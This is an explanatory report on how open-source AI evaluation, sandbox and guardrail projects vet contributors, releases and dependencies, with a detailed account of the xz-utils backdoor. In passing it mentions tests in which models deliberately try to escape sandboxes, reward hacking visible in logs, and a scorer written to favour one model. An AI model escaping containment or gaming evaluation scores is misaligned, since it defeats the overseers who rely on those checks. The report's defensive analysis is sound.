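# How open-source AI safety tools decide which contributors and dependencies to trust

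## What AI safety tools do and how outside code gets into them

AI safety tools are software for testing, containing or filtering AI systems. Much of this software is open source, so anyone may read the code, run it and propose changes. Government institutes, AI companies and independent researchers often run the same tools, which contain code from people none of them has met. The projects behind the tools must decide whose changes to accept and which outside software to build on, and because they cannot check everything, they have to take some code on trust.

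### Harnesses, sandboxes and guardrail libraries

An evaluation harness runs tests on an AI model and scores the results. A well-known one is Inspect, which the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, made open source in May 2024. UK AISI's *Inspect*, the introduction to the tool's documentation, divides a test into a dataset, a solver and a scorer. The dataset pairs each question with a target, usually the right answer. The solver puts the question to the model, in one step or many, and the scorer compares the model's output with the target.

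METR, a research group that measures what AI agents can do on their own, has built its evaluation platform on Inspect. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, gave up its own framework after a three-month trial of Inspect, according to UK AISI's *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook*. More than 240 people have contributed code to Inspect. The package was downloaded about 3.7 million times in 30 days in mid-2026, according to pepy.tech's *inspect-ai*, but that count includes automated installs and is a poor guide to the number of users.

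When a model under test writes a program, testers can run it in a sandbox, an isolated environment where a model's code or actions run without reaching the rest of the system. The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit, also open source, offers several levels of isolation, from ordinary containers to full virtual machines for high-risk work. UK AISI uses it internally and has helped METR, Apollo Research and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation adopt it, according to UK AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*.

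Guardrail libraries check or filter what goes into and comes out of models, mostly ones already in use. NeMo Guardrails, an open-source library from the chip company NVIDIA, applies the operator's chosen checks to inputs and outputs, and blocks or changes text that breaks the rules. Some people who depend on it may never have chosen it specifically, because the software company Red Hat includes it in OpenShift AI, a platform other companies use to run models. Red Hat's *Enabling AI safety with NeMo Guardrails* covers its use for detecting sensitive data and checking the actions of AI agents.

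### What a fault can do

A faulty harness reports wrong scores, often without crashing. *Position* (2026), a paper on the reliability of evaluation scores, describes a fault that arose while a 3,700-line harness was being built. Two parts of the program, written in different programming languages, interpreted the same result differently, and the harness silently recorded every script failure as a success.

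*Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) describes a test of whether a wrong hint would mislead a model. In a synthetic run, the scoring code marked 154 of 400 answers correct without the hint and 0 of 400 with it, an apparent penalty of 38.5 percentage points. When the experimenters read the answers, they found that every one marked wrong contained the correct answer followed by a source marker. The prompt had asked for the marker, but the scoring code had kept it as part of the answer. With the marker deleted, all 800 answers were correct and the difference disappeared.

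Findings about safety can depend on the same sort of detail. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) compared two ways of recognising a model's refusals, a keyword rule and a second model acting as judge. The keyword rule would have created, reversed or overstated four of five exploratory findings. In one case, an apparent fall of 14.2 points became a rise of 3.6 under the judge. The discrepancy came from a choice of method, but a reader who saw only the final score could not have distinguished it from a bug.

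An evaluation tool also needs a rule for when the scoring itself fails. Suppose a run has one right answer, one wrong answer, one crash in the scoring code and one unreadable verdict from a grading model. Under UK AISI's *Scoring Policy*, the accuracy is 1/2, because only the right and wrong answers count. Code that treated both failures as wrong answers would give 1/4. In a shared tool, such a mistake affects every user. Abbas, Waggoner and Olive (2025) warned in *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* that errors in Inspect Evals, a collection of ready-made tests that run on Inspect, could spread across the research community.

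A sandbox fails when something inside it reaches what it should not. UK AISI's main concern in 2025 was an agent damaging infrastructure by accident, although it also runs tests in which models deliberately try to escape. Containment can depend on settings that look routine. Inspect's automatically generated container setup blocks network access, but a custom configuration replaces that setup. UK AISI's *Sandboxing* cautions that unless the new file repeats the restriction, the container normally has outbound internet access.

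A fault in a guardrail library can let through what the operator meant to block, such as a customer's personal data in a reply. It can also block harmless text, a nuisance that users are likely to notice. Red Hat lets operators define a rule once and apply it to the tool calls of many agents, so a fault in checking that rule would affect all those agents.

These tools also tend to run where valuable credentials are accessible. A harness usually needs an API key, a secret string that gives access to a commercial model and charges the use to an account, and Inspect looks for the key in the environment where it runs. Scorers run in that environment too, even when a sandbox is in use, and only the work they explicitly send to the sandbox runs inside it. Even a short scoring function is therefore sensitive code. In May 2026, an attacker published a malicious version of Guardrails AI, a different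 guardrail library. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-45758*, an entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, the advice to anyone who had installed that version was to replace every credential accessible from the machine, including cloud keys and API keys.

### From a proposed change to an installed package

An open-source project keeps its code in a repository, usually on a hosting site such as GitHub. An outsider proposes a change by editing a copy of the code and opening a pull request, which submits the change for review. A maintainer has the authority to accept changes and often to release the project. The build pipeline is the set of automated jobs that test, scan, build and publish the code.

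Users mostly install these tools from a package registry, a public store of finished versions, rather than from the repository. The main registry for Python software, including Inspect, is PyPI. Publishing a new version there requires a release credential, which is a key, token or account permission. Almost every project also has dependencies, which are outside software needed to build, test or run it.

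SLSA, a security framework for the software supply chain, sorts threats by the stage at which they enter. Its *Threats & mitigations* covers unauthorised changes to the source, then dependencies and the build, and finally the upload and the registry. A project's exposure to most of these threats depends on four decisions about trust: who may submit a change, who may accept it, who may publish a release, and which outside software to use. Care over one does not make up for carelessness over another. In one real case from SLSA's *Supply chain threats*, a contractor with repository access at SushiSwap, a cryptocurrency project, pushed a malicious change that a second reviewer could have caught. At SolarWinds, a software company, the attacker compromised the build platform, so reviewing the source code would not have revealed the attack.

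### One bug fix, four decisions

In a hypothetical harness, a test asks for the population of a village, the target is 1250, and the model answers "1,250". The scoring function has a bug: it compares the two as text and marks the answer wrong because of the comma. Real harnesses also have to handle differences in format. Inspect's number matching strips thousands separators and currency signs before it compares, according to UK AISI's *Scorers*. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* reports that correct answers such as "115 students" were marked wrong because the accepted answer was the bare number. Scoring code can be very short. One of Inspect's built-in scorers, reprinted in UK AISI's *Custom Scorers*, uses a single text search to decide whether an answer is right.

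A user who has never contributed to the project notices the bug, writes one line that deletes commas before the comparison, adds a test and opens a pull request.

#### Who may submit

Traditionally, anyone with an account on the hosting site can submit code, and the project checks little else about them. It trusts that the account belongs to a real person who means well and understands the code they submitted. Some projects have become stricter. Inspect Evals now accepts pull requests only from contributors it has already approved, according to *inspect-evals 0.30.0* (2026), the package page from Generality Labs, the nonprofit that maintains the project.

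#### Who may accept

Most of the checking happens at this point. The build pipeline runs the tests, and the new one confirms that "1,250" now matches 1250 while "1,251" still does not. The maintainer reads the changed line and, if careful, considers what else might contain a comma. Much of Europe writes 3.5 as "3,5", which becomes 35 when the comma is deleted. An answer that lists the two numbers 3 and 5 has the same problem. The maintainer therefore asks the newcomer to delete a comma only when exactly three digits follow it. The newcomer makes the change, which still misreads a few European decimals, but fewer than before.

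A project still takes on trust anything that its tests don't cover and its maintainer didn't think to check. Rerunning every affected test in full would help, but it costs money. Abbas and colleagues reported that contributors checking new tests for Inspect Evals often ran only a random subset, capped at $100 or 10–20% of the data, and that this could miss rare but important cases. Users also have to trust the maintainer, whose own changes may go unreviewed by anyone else.

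#### Who may publish

Accepting the fix changes the repository, but a person or automated job with a release credential has to publish a new version before the fix can reach anyone's computer. The registry can check that the credential is valid, but that does not show that the package came from the code the maintainer reviewed. A provenance attestation, a signed record of a package's source and build process, can show this, but only if someone receiving the package compares the record with what they expected. Reading every release by hand is hardly realistic. UK AISI published ten versions of Inspect in the first 26 days of September 2026, according to the release list in its *inspect-ai 0.3.271* (2026).

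#### Which outside software

The comma fix needs no new dependency, and the maintainer can see that at a glance. If the newcomer had added a library for reading numbers, the maintainer would also have had to judge that library, including its contributors, maintainers and releases.

Users who install the fix also install many other packages. Inspect 0.3.271 has 41 direct dependencies. The project sets an upper version limit for only one, and for most of the others it sets a minimum version or no limit. A fresh installation will normally fetch the newest versions that these limits allow, including some that may have come out after the maintainers last ran their tests. Those packages have their own dependencies, an arrangement SLSA calls "highly recursive". Inspect is itself a dependency of Inspect Evals, whose November 2026 release accepts any version of Inspect from 0.3.285 onwards. A change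 to a scoring function in Inspect can therefore alter the results of tests in Inspect Evals without anyone at Inspect Evals having looked at the change.

### Newcomers, AI and the dispute over trust

Trust bootstrapping is the process by which a project comes to trust a contributor who has no history there. The contributor usually starts with a small fix, then makes a larger one, then adds a feature. A few contributors eventually gain authority over other people's changes. Manifund's *1 month full time contributing software to inspect*, a contributor's own report on a funding site, gives an idea of the effort involved. The planned work took seven months and ended with 56 accepted pull requests across the Inspect projects. Meridian Labs, whose founder created Inspect, based a package on part of this work. A maintainer can learn a good deal about a contributor's skill and persistence from such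 a record, but intent is harder to judge. In the xz-utils compromise of 2024, a contributor who had earned a maintainer's powers over several years misused them.

AI coding tools make a contributor's record harder to interpret, because a competent-looking fix now takes little effort to produce. An AI-assisted contribution is a change made with AI help that a person reviews, submits and takes responsibility for. An AI-authored contribution is a change that an AI agent wrote, and sometimes submitted, with little or no human review. The comma fix could be either, and the code would be identical. In the AI-assisted case, though, a person has thought about "3,5", or can at least answer when the maintainer brings it up.

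Projects have different rules for AI-assisted contributions. Under a policy text from Scientific Python, a community for research software, a person must direct the tool, review every line and be able to explain the change, and no fully autonomous agent may open the pull request. The *AI Contribution Guidelines* from Coder, a software company, apply special rules when AI generated most of a pull request. Someone who had an AI write the comma fix and then checked it thoroughly would meet Scientific Python's review requirement but still fall under Coder's special rules. Both policies are hard to enforce because maintainers see the finished code and mostly have to take the submitter's word for how it was produced.

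Maintainers and security researchers disagree about what trust should be based on. Some want a project to know who is behind an account before it relies on that person's work. Others would rather check the change, the build and the package, regardless of who sent them. A third view is that the submitter's name and tools matter less than their willingness to take responsibility for every line. Many projects also go by the contributor's record, letting people do more as more of their work is accepted. These views conflict when a contributor has a good record but no known name, or when a change is sound but nobody will take responsibility for it.

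## How evaluation, sandbox and guardrail projects vet contributors today

Inspect Evals has a long public guide for contributors, while Inspect has much less written guidance. Both are hosted under the same UK government account on GitHub, but UK AISI develops Inspect with Meridian Labs, and Generality Labs maintains Inspect Evals.

### Sending a fix to Inspect Evals

In May 2026, Inspect Evals still welcomed bug fixes from anyone. By late September, it had restricted contributions to approved contributors, according to UK AISI's *inspect-evals 0.22.0* (2026), the package page for that month's release.

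Everyone else can open an issue, a public report of a problem, and upload the log of a test run that shows it. The maintainers use the log to work out what caused the problem and how serious it is. The user who noticed the comma bug would send a log of the wrongly marked answer. A maintainer could see the fault without running the user's code, but somebody on the project would have to write the fix. The November package page from Generality Labs has no criteria for becoming an approved contributor.

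The checks on the pull request itself are older than this restriction. Under Inspect Evals' *Technical Contribution Guide*, as of May 2026, a contributor starts by opening an issue that describes the bug and assigning it to themselves. This lets a maintainer object early and shows others that someone is already working on the problem.

The contributor then makes the change and adds tests for any nontrivial logic. They also run the affected evaluation on a few questions, ten in the guide's example, and read the transcripts where that would help. If the change could alter anyone's results, they raise the evaluation's version number. The comma fix would need a new number because a model that writes thousands separators would score higher after the fix, and anyone comparing the old and new scores should know that the scorer changed.

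In Inspect Evals, a language model reviews each pull request first. The project asks contributors to address the model's comments where they can, which saves time for the human reviewer, who usually responds within a couple of days. Reviewers test the code themselves. The contributor is responsible for fixing any problems the reviewers find, though a reviewer may fix small ones, such as formatting, directly in the pull request.

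The build pipeline also runs the project's tests, except for the slow ones, which run overnight. A change that breaks a slow test could therefore be in the repository for hours before anyone finds out, unless the contributor ran that test first, as the guide requires.

Two further tools, actionlint and zizmor, check the files that define the build pipeline for errors and security weaknesses respectively. Any zizmor finding of low severity or above fails the check unless the project has explicitly waived it. The pipeline runs with the project's permissions, so a weakness in these files can matter even when the evaluation code is sound.

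### Rules for AI-written code

Inspect Evals recommends coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run code for a user. Based on their experience, its maintainers think agents currently work best when paired with a human.

A person must review and test all AI-written production code before submitting it. An agent may open a pull request only as a draft, and the person running the agent must read the code before marking the draft ready for review. Scientific Python is stricter and bans pull requests from fully autonomous agents.

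Replies to human reviewers must come from the contributor. The maintainers accept AI-generated code and documentation if the quality is good enough, but they don't want to converse with an unlabelled AI. Contributors may use AI to write the opening description of a pull request and to answer comments labelled as AI-generated, such as those from the automatic review, so two models can exchange comments on a change before a human reviewer joins in. The maintainers have promised to label their own AI-generated comments.

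The rule about replies probably builds more trust than the rule about reviewing code, because a maintainer can ask the contributor about the change and judge the answer. A contributor could still copy the answer from a chatbot, so this rule also relies on honesty, though somewhat less.

The Inspect Evals repository has a separate file of instructions for agents, *AGENTS.md*. In the March 2026 version, agents must always open pull requests as drafts and must not reply directly to human reviewers. If the user tells an agent to comment anyway, the agent should add its name to the comment.

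Under the instructions, an agent bringing an existing test up to the project's standards works through a checklist and rates how well it understands each item. If its confidence is high, it makes any needed fix. If its confidence is medium, it does its best and writes down its questions. If its confidence is low, it writes down its questions and leaves the item unchanged. The human can use these notes to decide where to look, if the agent is usually less confident about the items it gets wrong.

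Inspect Evals also recommends settings that stop an agent from pushing code straight to the main branch, the version everyone else builds on. The settings guard against accidents by an agent, but they are on the contributor's own computer, so the contributor can change them.

### Supervised volunteers

The project used to keep a much closer watch on people writing new tests. Abbas and colleagues organised volunteers into five-week cohorts, each with one technical project manager and five to ten engineers. After an onboarding week, the volunteers wrote plans for what a test would measure, how it would score answers and how they would verify it. The project manager and another volunteer reviewed each plan before coding began and the draft pull request later. Volunteers also worked in pairs and ran each other's tests on part of the data.

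The project built trust through regular personal contact. By the time the code was ready, a manager had worked with its author for weeks and had seen how they approached a problem. Some volunteers later took on much larger roles. According to a 2025 funding request from Arcadia Impact, the organisation that then ran Inspect Evals, one volunteer who joined in July 2024 became the project's main senior engineer, on a paid contract, in January 2025. People outside the cohorts followed a written guide, and the maintainers answered their questions and reviewed their code.

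New tests also had to reproduce known results. The team ran leading models on a subset of the questions and compared the scores with those from the original implementation. Any difference of more than 5% had to be investigated. Abbas and colleagues found such differences fairly common, because researchers often leave out details such as the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's answers are.

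The team also read logs by hand to check that a leading model or a human could complete the tasks, because a broken tool in a test can make a capable model look weak. Logs can also reveal reward hacking, in which a model scores points in a way the test's designers did not intend. The automated pipeline ran only basic tests at that time, so people had to repeat the manual checks whenever an implementation changed.

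This work took more staff time than the project had. For late 2025, Arcadia Impact asked UK AISI to fund the equivalent of three full-time staff, up from 1.5, but received funding for 1.2. Arcadia aimed to give every pull request a first response within three days, but expected to have about two-thirds of the minimum engineering hours it needed to meet its targets reliably. Donors gave the $50,000 it requested to fill the gap.

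Arcadia Impact interviewed researchers, collected comments from staff at UK AISI and its US counterpart, and reported that users didn't fully trust the implementations despite the checks. Many ran their own checks before relying on a test, duplicating work the project was set up to save. Their complaints included crashes and badly configured tools that failed silently.

### What the register vouches for

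On 8 May 2026, Inspect Evals stopped accepting code for new evaluations. It had more than 120 by then, and its maintainers no longer thought they could keep them all reliable and compatible in a single package. Thorough checks on every submission caused too much friction, as they explain in *About the Register*, and some evaluations needed conflicting versions of the same dependency. New evaluations now stay in their authors' own repositories, and Inspect Evals lists them in a register.

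A register entry is a short file that points to an outside repository and to one commit, a saved state of the code with its own 40-character identifier. Users download that exact state, install its dependencies and run the test. If the author later changes the code, users who follow the register still get the old version until somebody proposes the new commit and Inspect Evals accepts it. Under the register's rules, proposing a commit counts as vouching for the test at that commit.

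Every new or changed entry goes through automated checks that nobody can override. These confirm that the file has the right format, the repository is public, the commit exists and no other test has the same name. A pull request may add at most ten entries.

Claude, Anthropic's language model, then reviews new entries and significant changes, such as a move to a different commit. It checks that the test exists, has the parts it needs to run and does what its description says. It also looks for security problems, namely cryptocurrency mining, credential theft, arbitrary shell commands, and settings that would run a model's code on the user's machine without isolation. A problem in any of these checks blocks the entry until the author fixes it or a maintainer waives the block. Authors who think Claude is wrong can appeal to the maintainers. A reviewer also contacts anyone named in the entry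 as a maintainer of the test, which makes it harder to list somebody's work without their knowledge.

These checks cover much less than the old process did. Inspect Evals used to require tests to meet its standards on validity and scoring, but authors can now get a test listed without meeting them. Most quality checks inform users but don't block a listing. A test with the comma bug could pass every blocking check, because it would run, match its description and contain nothing malicious. Users have to trust the outside author's scoring or check it themselves, as many already did.

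Because the commit is pinned, someone who takes over an author's account can't silently change what register users download. An update to one test also can't break another, because users install each one separately. But pinning the commit covers only the author's own code, so dependencies can still change unless the author pins their versions too. The results on a test's page can also come from an earlier commit than the one users download, and an update to those results alone does not trigger Claude's review.

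Inspect Evals has described the current checks as fairly minimal and is considering baseline standards for entry.

### Who writes and publishes Inspect

Inspect has published few rules of its own. On 29 August 2025, Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, detected no contribution guide, security policy or code-owners file in Inspect's repository. A code-owners file names the people who should review changes to each part of the code. UK AISI's September 2026 package page has instructions for running tests and formatting checks, but no rules about review or AI use.

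Pull requests give a better idea of who shapes the project. By 5 September 2025, 155 accounts had opened 1,613 pull requests, 1,000 of which came from just three accounts. Two of the three carry the name of JJ Allaire, who created Inspect, and together they opened 655, or 41% of the total.

Ten accounts had collaborator status, which a project gives to people it has invited to work on the repository. They opened 1,119 pull requests, or 69% of the total. Of the other 494, more than 100 came from accounts named after UK AISI or the government departments behind it, and 33 came from Dependabot, a program that proposes updates to dependencies. Everyone else opened about 350, a little over a fifth of the total. Some of those people appear from their account names to work at Apollo Research, so they were probably not strangers to the project.

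On these figures, most of the contributors UK AISI counts have made only a few changes. Newcomers' fixes go to a small group who know the code well and should be able to review them well. It is less clear who reviews the group's own work. By September 2025 the project had accepted 91% of the pull requests it had closed, after an average of about a day, and there was one comment for every three pull requests. The count may leave out comments on particular lines of code, and colleagues can discuss changes elsewhere, so the low number doesn't show that nobody reviewed the changes.

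Publishing rights were even more concentrated. In September 2025, two accounts could manage the Inspect package on PyPI. One was Allaire's, and the other's name suggests it belongs to the Inspect team at UK AISI. Socket, a company that scans packages for malicious code, still listed two accounts in December.

Those accounts may not be the only way to publish. The dependencies Ecosyste.ms recorded in April 2024 include an automated GitHub job for uploading Inspect to PyPI. Someone who can change or start such a job may be able to release a version without a PyPI account. A short list of accounts leaves fewer passwords to steal, but a single malicious release can still reach everyone who installs a fresh copy, as happened with Guardrails AI in May 2026.

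### How other projects compare

LM Evaluation Harness, from the research group EleutherAI, runs standard tests on language models. NVIDIA's garak probes models for security weaknesses and, according to its website, is updated by both the company and the community. The table compares their rules with those of Inspect and Inspect Evals.

"Not published" means the project's guide, package page or repository data had nothing on the point at that date, though the project may still have a rule. For garak, Ecosyste.ms lists which files exist but not their contents, so "Not listed" marks points that those files may well cover.

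| Project | Who can merge | Signed agreement or sign-off | AI policy | Dependency pinning | Publishing method | Security contact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect | Not published; ten accounts with collaborator status (Sept 2025) | Not published (Sept 2026) | Not published (Sept 2026) | Version ranges for users, exact versions available to developers (Sept 2026) | Automated GitHub job (Apr 2024); two PyPI accounts (Dec 2025) | Not published (Aug 2025) |
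| Inspect Evals | Maintainers; only approved contributors may submit (Nov 2026) | Not published (May 2026) | Human review, drafts for agents, human replies (May 2026) | Mostly minimum versions, one exact version (Nov 2026) | Not published (Nov 2026) | Not published (Nov 2026) |
| LM Evaluation Harness | Not published; has a code-owners file (Sept 2025) | Licence agreement at first pull request (June 2026) | Not published (June 2026) | No exact pins in build pipeline (Aug 2025) | Automated GitHub job (Aug 2025) | Not published (Aug 2025) |
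| garak | Not listed; has a code-owners file (May 2025) | Not listed (May 2025) | Not listed (May 2025) | Not listed (May 2025) | Not listed (May 2025) | Has a security policy file (May 2025) |

First-time contributors to LM Evaluation Harness must accept a contributor licence agreement, a legal document about the project's right to use their code. A program posts instructions on their first pull request. Anyone who adds a new test must also run it on a publicly available model and compare the scores with published ones. Inspect Evals had a similar requirement, but the LM Evaluation Harness guide sets no limit on how far the scores can differ.

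Scorecard, an automated tool that grades open-source projects on their security practices, gave this project 5.8 out of 10 on 11 August 2025, according to Ecosyste.ms. Of 30 recent changes, 22 had a recorded approval from a reviewer. The other eight may have had an informal review or none.

Scorecard also checked the build pipeline of LM Evaluation Harness, which used ready-made steps from other projects in 17 places. It found no dangerous patterns in the pipeline and no known unfixed vulnerabilities, but none of the 17 references specified the exact code by its hash, a long identifier that changes whenever the code does. Projects often refer to such steps by a short label such as "v4", which the step's owner can later move to different code. Inspect's pipeline used labels of this kind in April 2024.

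A grade like this covers only what an outside program can access. Scorecard could not read the project's branch protection settings, which determine whether GitHub blocks a change that nobody has approved. These settings matter more than the code-owners file, because GitHub can request a review from the people in that file without requiring it.

### Honest mistakes and bad faith

Most of these rules, such as required tests, exist to catch mistakes. The person who makes a change usually writes the new tests for it. An honest contributor uses them to look for cases they may have missed, but someone who wants a faulty change accepted has no reason to write a test that would expose it. Passing the new tests is therefore weak evidence of good intent. The older tests are better evidence because other people wrote them.

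Comparisons with published scores are also harder for a contributor to influence, because the expected score comes from outside the project. A change that moved the scores a lot would stand out, whatever the contributor's motive. Inspect Evals had good reasons to allow a 5% margin, but a small distortion would fit within it. Version numbers can later help users identify which results a bad change affected. The contributor first decides whether a change needs a new version number, though a reviewer can disagree.

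The AI rules rely almost entirely on good faith. They keep careless submissions away from reviewers and make someone answerable for the code, which is useful when the main problem is people who haven't read what they submit. A person with harmful intentions could follow all of them, and would probably answer questions willingly. Licence agreements have a similar limit. A signature might help trace someone who used their real name, but agreeing through a GitHub account doesn't prove who the account holder is.

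A few rules directly address deliberate harm. The clearest example is Claude's security review for the register, which looks for specific kinds of malicious behaviour. The Inspect Evals register guide has no figures for how often the review misses such code or flags harmless code. Even if it made neither error, the review could miss a scorer written to favour one model, because that can look like an ordinary bug, while code that steals a password has to do something a reviewer can recognise as suspicious. This gap matters especially for evaluation tools, where a wrong score can be the only damage.

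The scan of build workflows also helps against deliberate harm, because it can find a weakness before anyone exploits it. Human review can catch both errors and malice, but only if reviewers have time to think about what a change might be intended to do, and Inspect Evals reviewers were short of that time in 2025.

Limiting pull requests to approved contributors goes further than any of these measures, because a stranger's code never reaches the reviewer. However, it does not protect against someone who already has approval. The contribution guides of Inspect Evals and LM Evaluation Harness do not require a second person to approve a maintainer's own change, though the projects may enforce this through GitHub settings that outsiders cannot see. Under the published rules alone, someone who patiently earned a maintainer's powers would face fewer checks than a newcomer submitting a one-line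 fix.

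## How a trusted maintainer compromised xz-utils

xz-utils is a set of free compression tools that most Linux systems include. Lasse Collin helped start the project in 2005 and later ran it alone, as an unpaid hobby. A contributor known only by the account name Jia Tan earned the powers of a co-maintainer, and in early 2024 published two versions containing a backdoor, a hidden way into the servers that installed them. The holder of a particular secret key could have run commands on an affected server without logging in.

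### Useful work, then pressure

Jia Tan first wrote to the project's mailing list on 29 October 2021, with a harmless patch that added a settings file for text editors, according to Cox's *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024). More patches followed, and Collin merged the first of them in February 2022.

After the attack, Collin reviewed the Jia Tan account's commits and marked most of them as fine in his notes on Tukaani, the project's website. Most of the faults he found were ordinary, such as a memory leak and some needlessly complicated code. He noted twice that he had eventually given in to something Jia Tan wanted, both times over a harmless matter.

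Przymus and Durieux (2025), in *Wolves in the Repository*, sorted the lines the Jia Tan account had changed and found that documentation and translations outweighed everything else. Such work takes less knowledge of the project than writing code and attracts less scrutiny, but it still builds a record of regular activity. Jia Tan also reviewed other people's patches reasonably well, including some complicated ones.

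In November 2021, the account submitted a change to libarchive, a separate project, that replaced a function with a less secure version, and libarchive's maintainers merged it. In *On the critical path to implant backdoors*, Lins, Mayrhofer and colleagues (2024) could not tell whether this change was related to the later attack.

In April 2022, other accounts began to complain about Collin. The first, Jigar Kumar, objected that Collin had not yet accepted one of Jia Tan's patches, although he had already accepted four others. On 19 May, an account named Dennis Ens asked whether anyone still maintained the Java version of the software. Collin apologised for being slow and said that he had too little time and that Jia Tan might have a bigger role in future.

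The messages then became harsher. Kumar wrote on 7 June that nothing would progress until there was a new maintainer. Collin answered that he had not lost interest, but that long-term mental health problems, among other things, had limited what he could do. He also reminded the list that his work was unpaid. A week later Kumar asked, "Why delay what your repo needs?" Ens expressed sympathy about Collin's health and suggested that he hand over part of the project. On 29 June, Collin wrote that Jia Tan was "practically a co-maintainer already".

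The pressure campaign probably hurried a decision that Collin was already considering. Cox goes further and concludes that the campaign worked, but Collin had mentioned a bigger role for Jia Tan on 19 May, before the worst of the messages and in reply to a fairly polite question. He was short of time and had found a capable helper.

### Commit and release rights

By the end of December 2022, Jia Tan could merge changes without asking Collin. The project was also moving to GitHub, where Przymus and Durieux say Jia Tan created its organisation and repository in December, and so owned them. Cox, however, says Jia Tan's account joined the organisation in October. Collin kept sole control of the older website and its repositories.

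Sources also differ on when Jia Tan began publishing releases. Cox gives March 2023, with version 5.4.2. According to Collin's review notes, Jia Tan signed only that version's tag (its label in the repository), while Collin made and signed the archive that people downloaded. Jia Tan then made the archives for the next four versions in that series and one version in an older series. Collin later checked all five and found nothing malicious, so the account had a clean publishing record before its first bad release.

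Other projects also relied on Jia Tan's new status. OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that looks for bugs by feeding programs unusual inputs, made the account its main contact for xz-utils in March 2023, after Collin confirmed the change. In July, Jia Tan asked OSS-Fuzz to switch off one feature of xz-utils during its tests. According to Lins and colleagues, a bot labelled the request ready to merge because it came from a listed contact with a history in that project, and OSS-Fuzz soon accepted it.

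The backdoor later depended on that feature, but the request had a real technical reason at the time, because the feature did not work with the testing tools. A newcomer called Hans Jansen had contributed the feature in June, and Collin had reworked the code before Jia Tan merged it.

### Two bad releases

On 23 February 2024, Jia Tan added files containing the hidden code to the project's test data. A compression tool needs odd and deliberately damaged files for testing, and reviewers cannot read these like code. According to the project's notes, written long before Jia Tan arrived, many of the test files had no better source code than the files themselves.

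Version 5.6.0 came out the next day. Jia Tan emailed a developer of Fedora, a Linux distribution, to get it into Fedora's next release. Debian, another distribution, added it to its "unstable" branch on 26 February. In early March, a tool that checks how programs use memory began reporting errors on Red Hat's distributions. Jia Tan published a supposed fix, which Cox calls a misdirection, and on 9 March released 5.6.1 with a revised backdoor.

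Collin seems to have suspected nothing. On 20 March, he sent the Linux kernel's developers a patch to their list of maintainers, with the comment "Nowadays Jia Tan is the other maintainer." Five days later, the Hans Jansen account reappeared and asked Debian to update to version 5.6.1. Several other accounts with no trace elsewhere on the internet supported the request, and Debian updated on 27 March.

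### Why the archive could differ from the repository

GitHub automatically makes an archive of the code for every release, and its contents match the repository exactly. Many projects written in C, like xz-utils, also publish an archive that a maintainer makes by hand. The custom dates from before public repositories, when archives were the main way to distribute source code. The maintainer runs a program that generates build files and documentation and packs them with the source, so the distributions don't have to generate them.

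It was therefore normal for an xz-utils archive to contain files that weren't in the repository. In the archives for 5.6.0 and 5.6.1, Jia Tan had altered one of these files so that it activated the hidden code when certain distributions built their packages. The repository never contained the altered file, and without it the test files were harmless, as Collin explained in *xz backdoor* (2024).

This meant that the people who might have noticed something weren't looking at the software that users installed. A volunteer who read every change in the public repository would have found only some unreadable test data. Debian built its package from the archive. Hardly anyone reads the archive, because most of the extra material in it is long, dull and generated by a program.

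Debian's use of the archive was not unusual. Lins and colleagues looked at about 61 Debian packages that popular server software depends on. Only 10 came from the automatic archive. The researchers could not trace the source of nine, and the remaining 42 or so came from hand-made archives or other sources.

### Half a second

Andres Freund, a database developer at Microsoft, found the backdoor by accident. He noticed that logins over SSH, the usual way to reach a remote Linux machine, were using a lot of processor time on computers running Debian's unstable branch. He had also seen errors from the memory checker. In his report, *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (2024), he wrote that a failed login took 0.3 seconds without the new version of xz-utils and 0.8 seconds with it.

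Freund, who said he was not a security researcher, first suspected Debian's package, then found the fault in the archives the project itself had published. He warned Debian and a private mailing list for Linux distributions on 28 March, and told the public on 29 March, 34 days after version 5.6.0 was released.

Weeks earlier, other people had seen one of the same symptoms, memory errors on Red Hat's systems. The backdoor caused these errors, but Jia Tan, the maintainer who had planted it, explained them. Users normally report strange errors to the maintainer, which in this case gave Jia Tan a chance to deal with the evidence. Freund avoided this by reporting to the distributions instead of the project.

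Debian reverted to an older version on 28 March and later rebuilt its package-building machines. The compromised versions had mostly reached pre-release systems, including a Fedora beta. Red Hat found no further tampering on affected systems, but reinstalled or rebuilt all its own machines running the affected Fedora versions. Collin published clean releases on 29 May 2024, after reviewing more than a year of his former co-maintainer's work.

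### Which of the four decisions failed

Letting anyone submit changes did little harm by itself. Jia Tan's early patches were useful, and the attack came only after the account had gained much more control over the project. Requiring proof of identity might have deterred the attacker, though people can steal or borrow identities.

The first failure was in deciding who could accept changes. With commit rights, Jia Tan could add the test files without anyone's approval. Lins and colleagues suggest requiring a second person to approve each change, but at xz-utils that person would have been Collin, and he could not have read the test files either. Collin is also recorded as the committer of a late February change with a tiny deliberate error that disabled a sandboxing feature, and Cox thinks he probably missed the error. A second approval would have made the attack harder, but might well not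 have stopped it.

Most of the damage came from the decision about who could publish releases, because the trigger reached users only through archives that Jia Tan had made. Each archive had a valid signature, which proved that Jia Tan had made it but not that its contents matched the repository.

Collin had earlier noticed wrong information about file ownership and permissions in the archive for 5.4.5. Jia Tan would not admit to a simple mistake, so Collin built his own copy of the archive and compared the two. He found nothing else wrong and let the release go ahead. The same comparison would probably have exposed the altered file in 5.6.0, but Collin had made it for 5.4.5 only because he noticed something odd. A reproducible build from the bad 5.6.0 archive would have included the backdoor too.

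The failure in choosing outside software happened further down the supply chain, at the Linux distributions. OpenSSH, which handles SSH logins, does not itself use xz-utils. But Debian and several other distributions had modified OpenSSH to work with systemd, which manages services on Linux, and a systemd library used xz-utils. A fault in xz-utils, a compression tool, could therefore affect who got into a server, although OpenSSH's developers had never chosen to depend on it. On 29 February 2024, a contributor proposed that systemd's library stop loading xz-utils automatically. Developers accepted the change on 5 March, but it had not reached the systems Freund was testing.

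Gradual release helped more than any of these checks. Debian and Fedora give new versions to volunteers and developers before everyone else, and Freund was using one of those early versions.

### What nobody knows about Jia Tan

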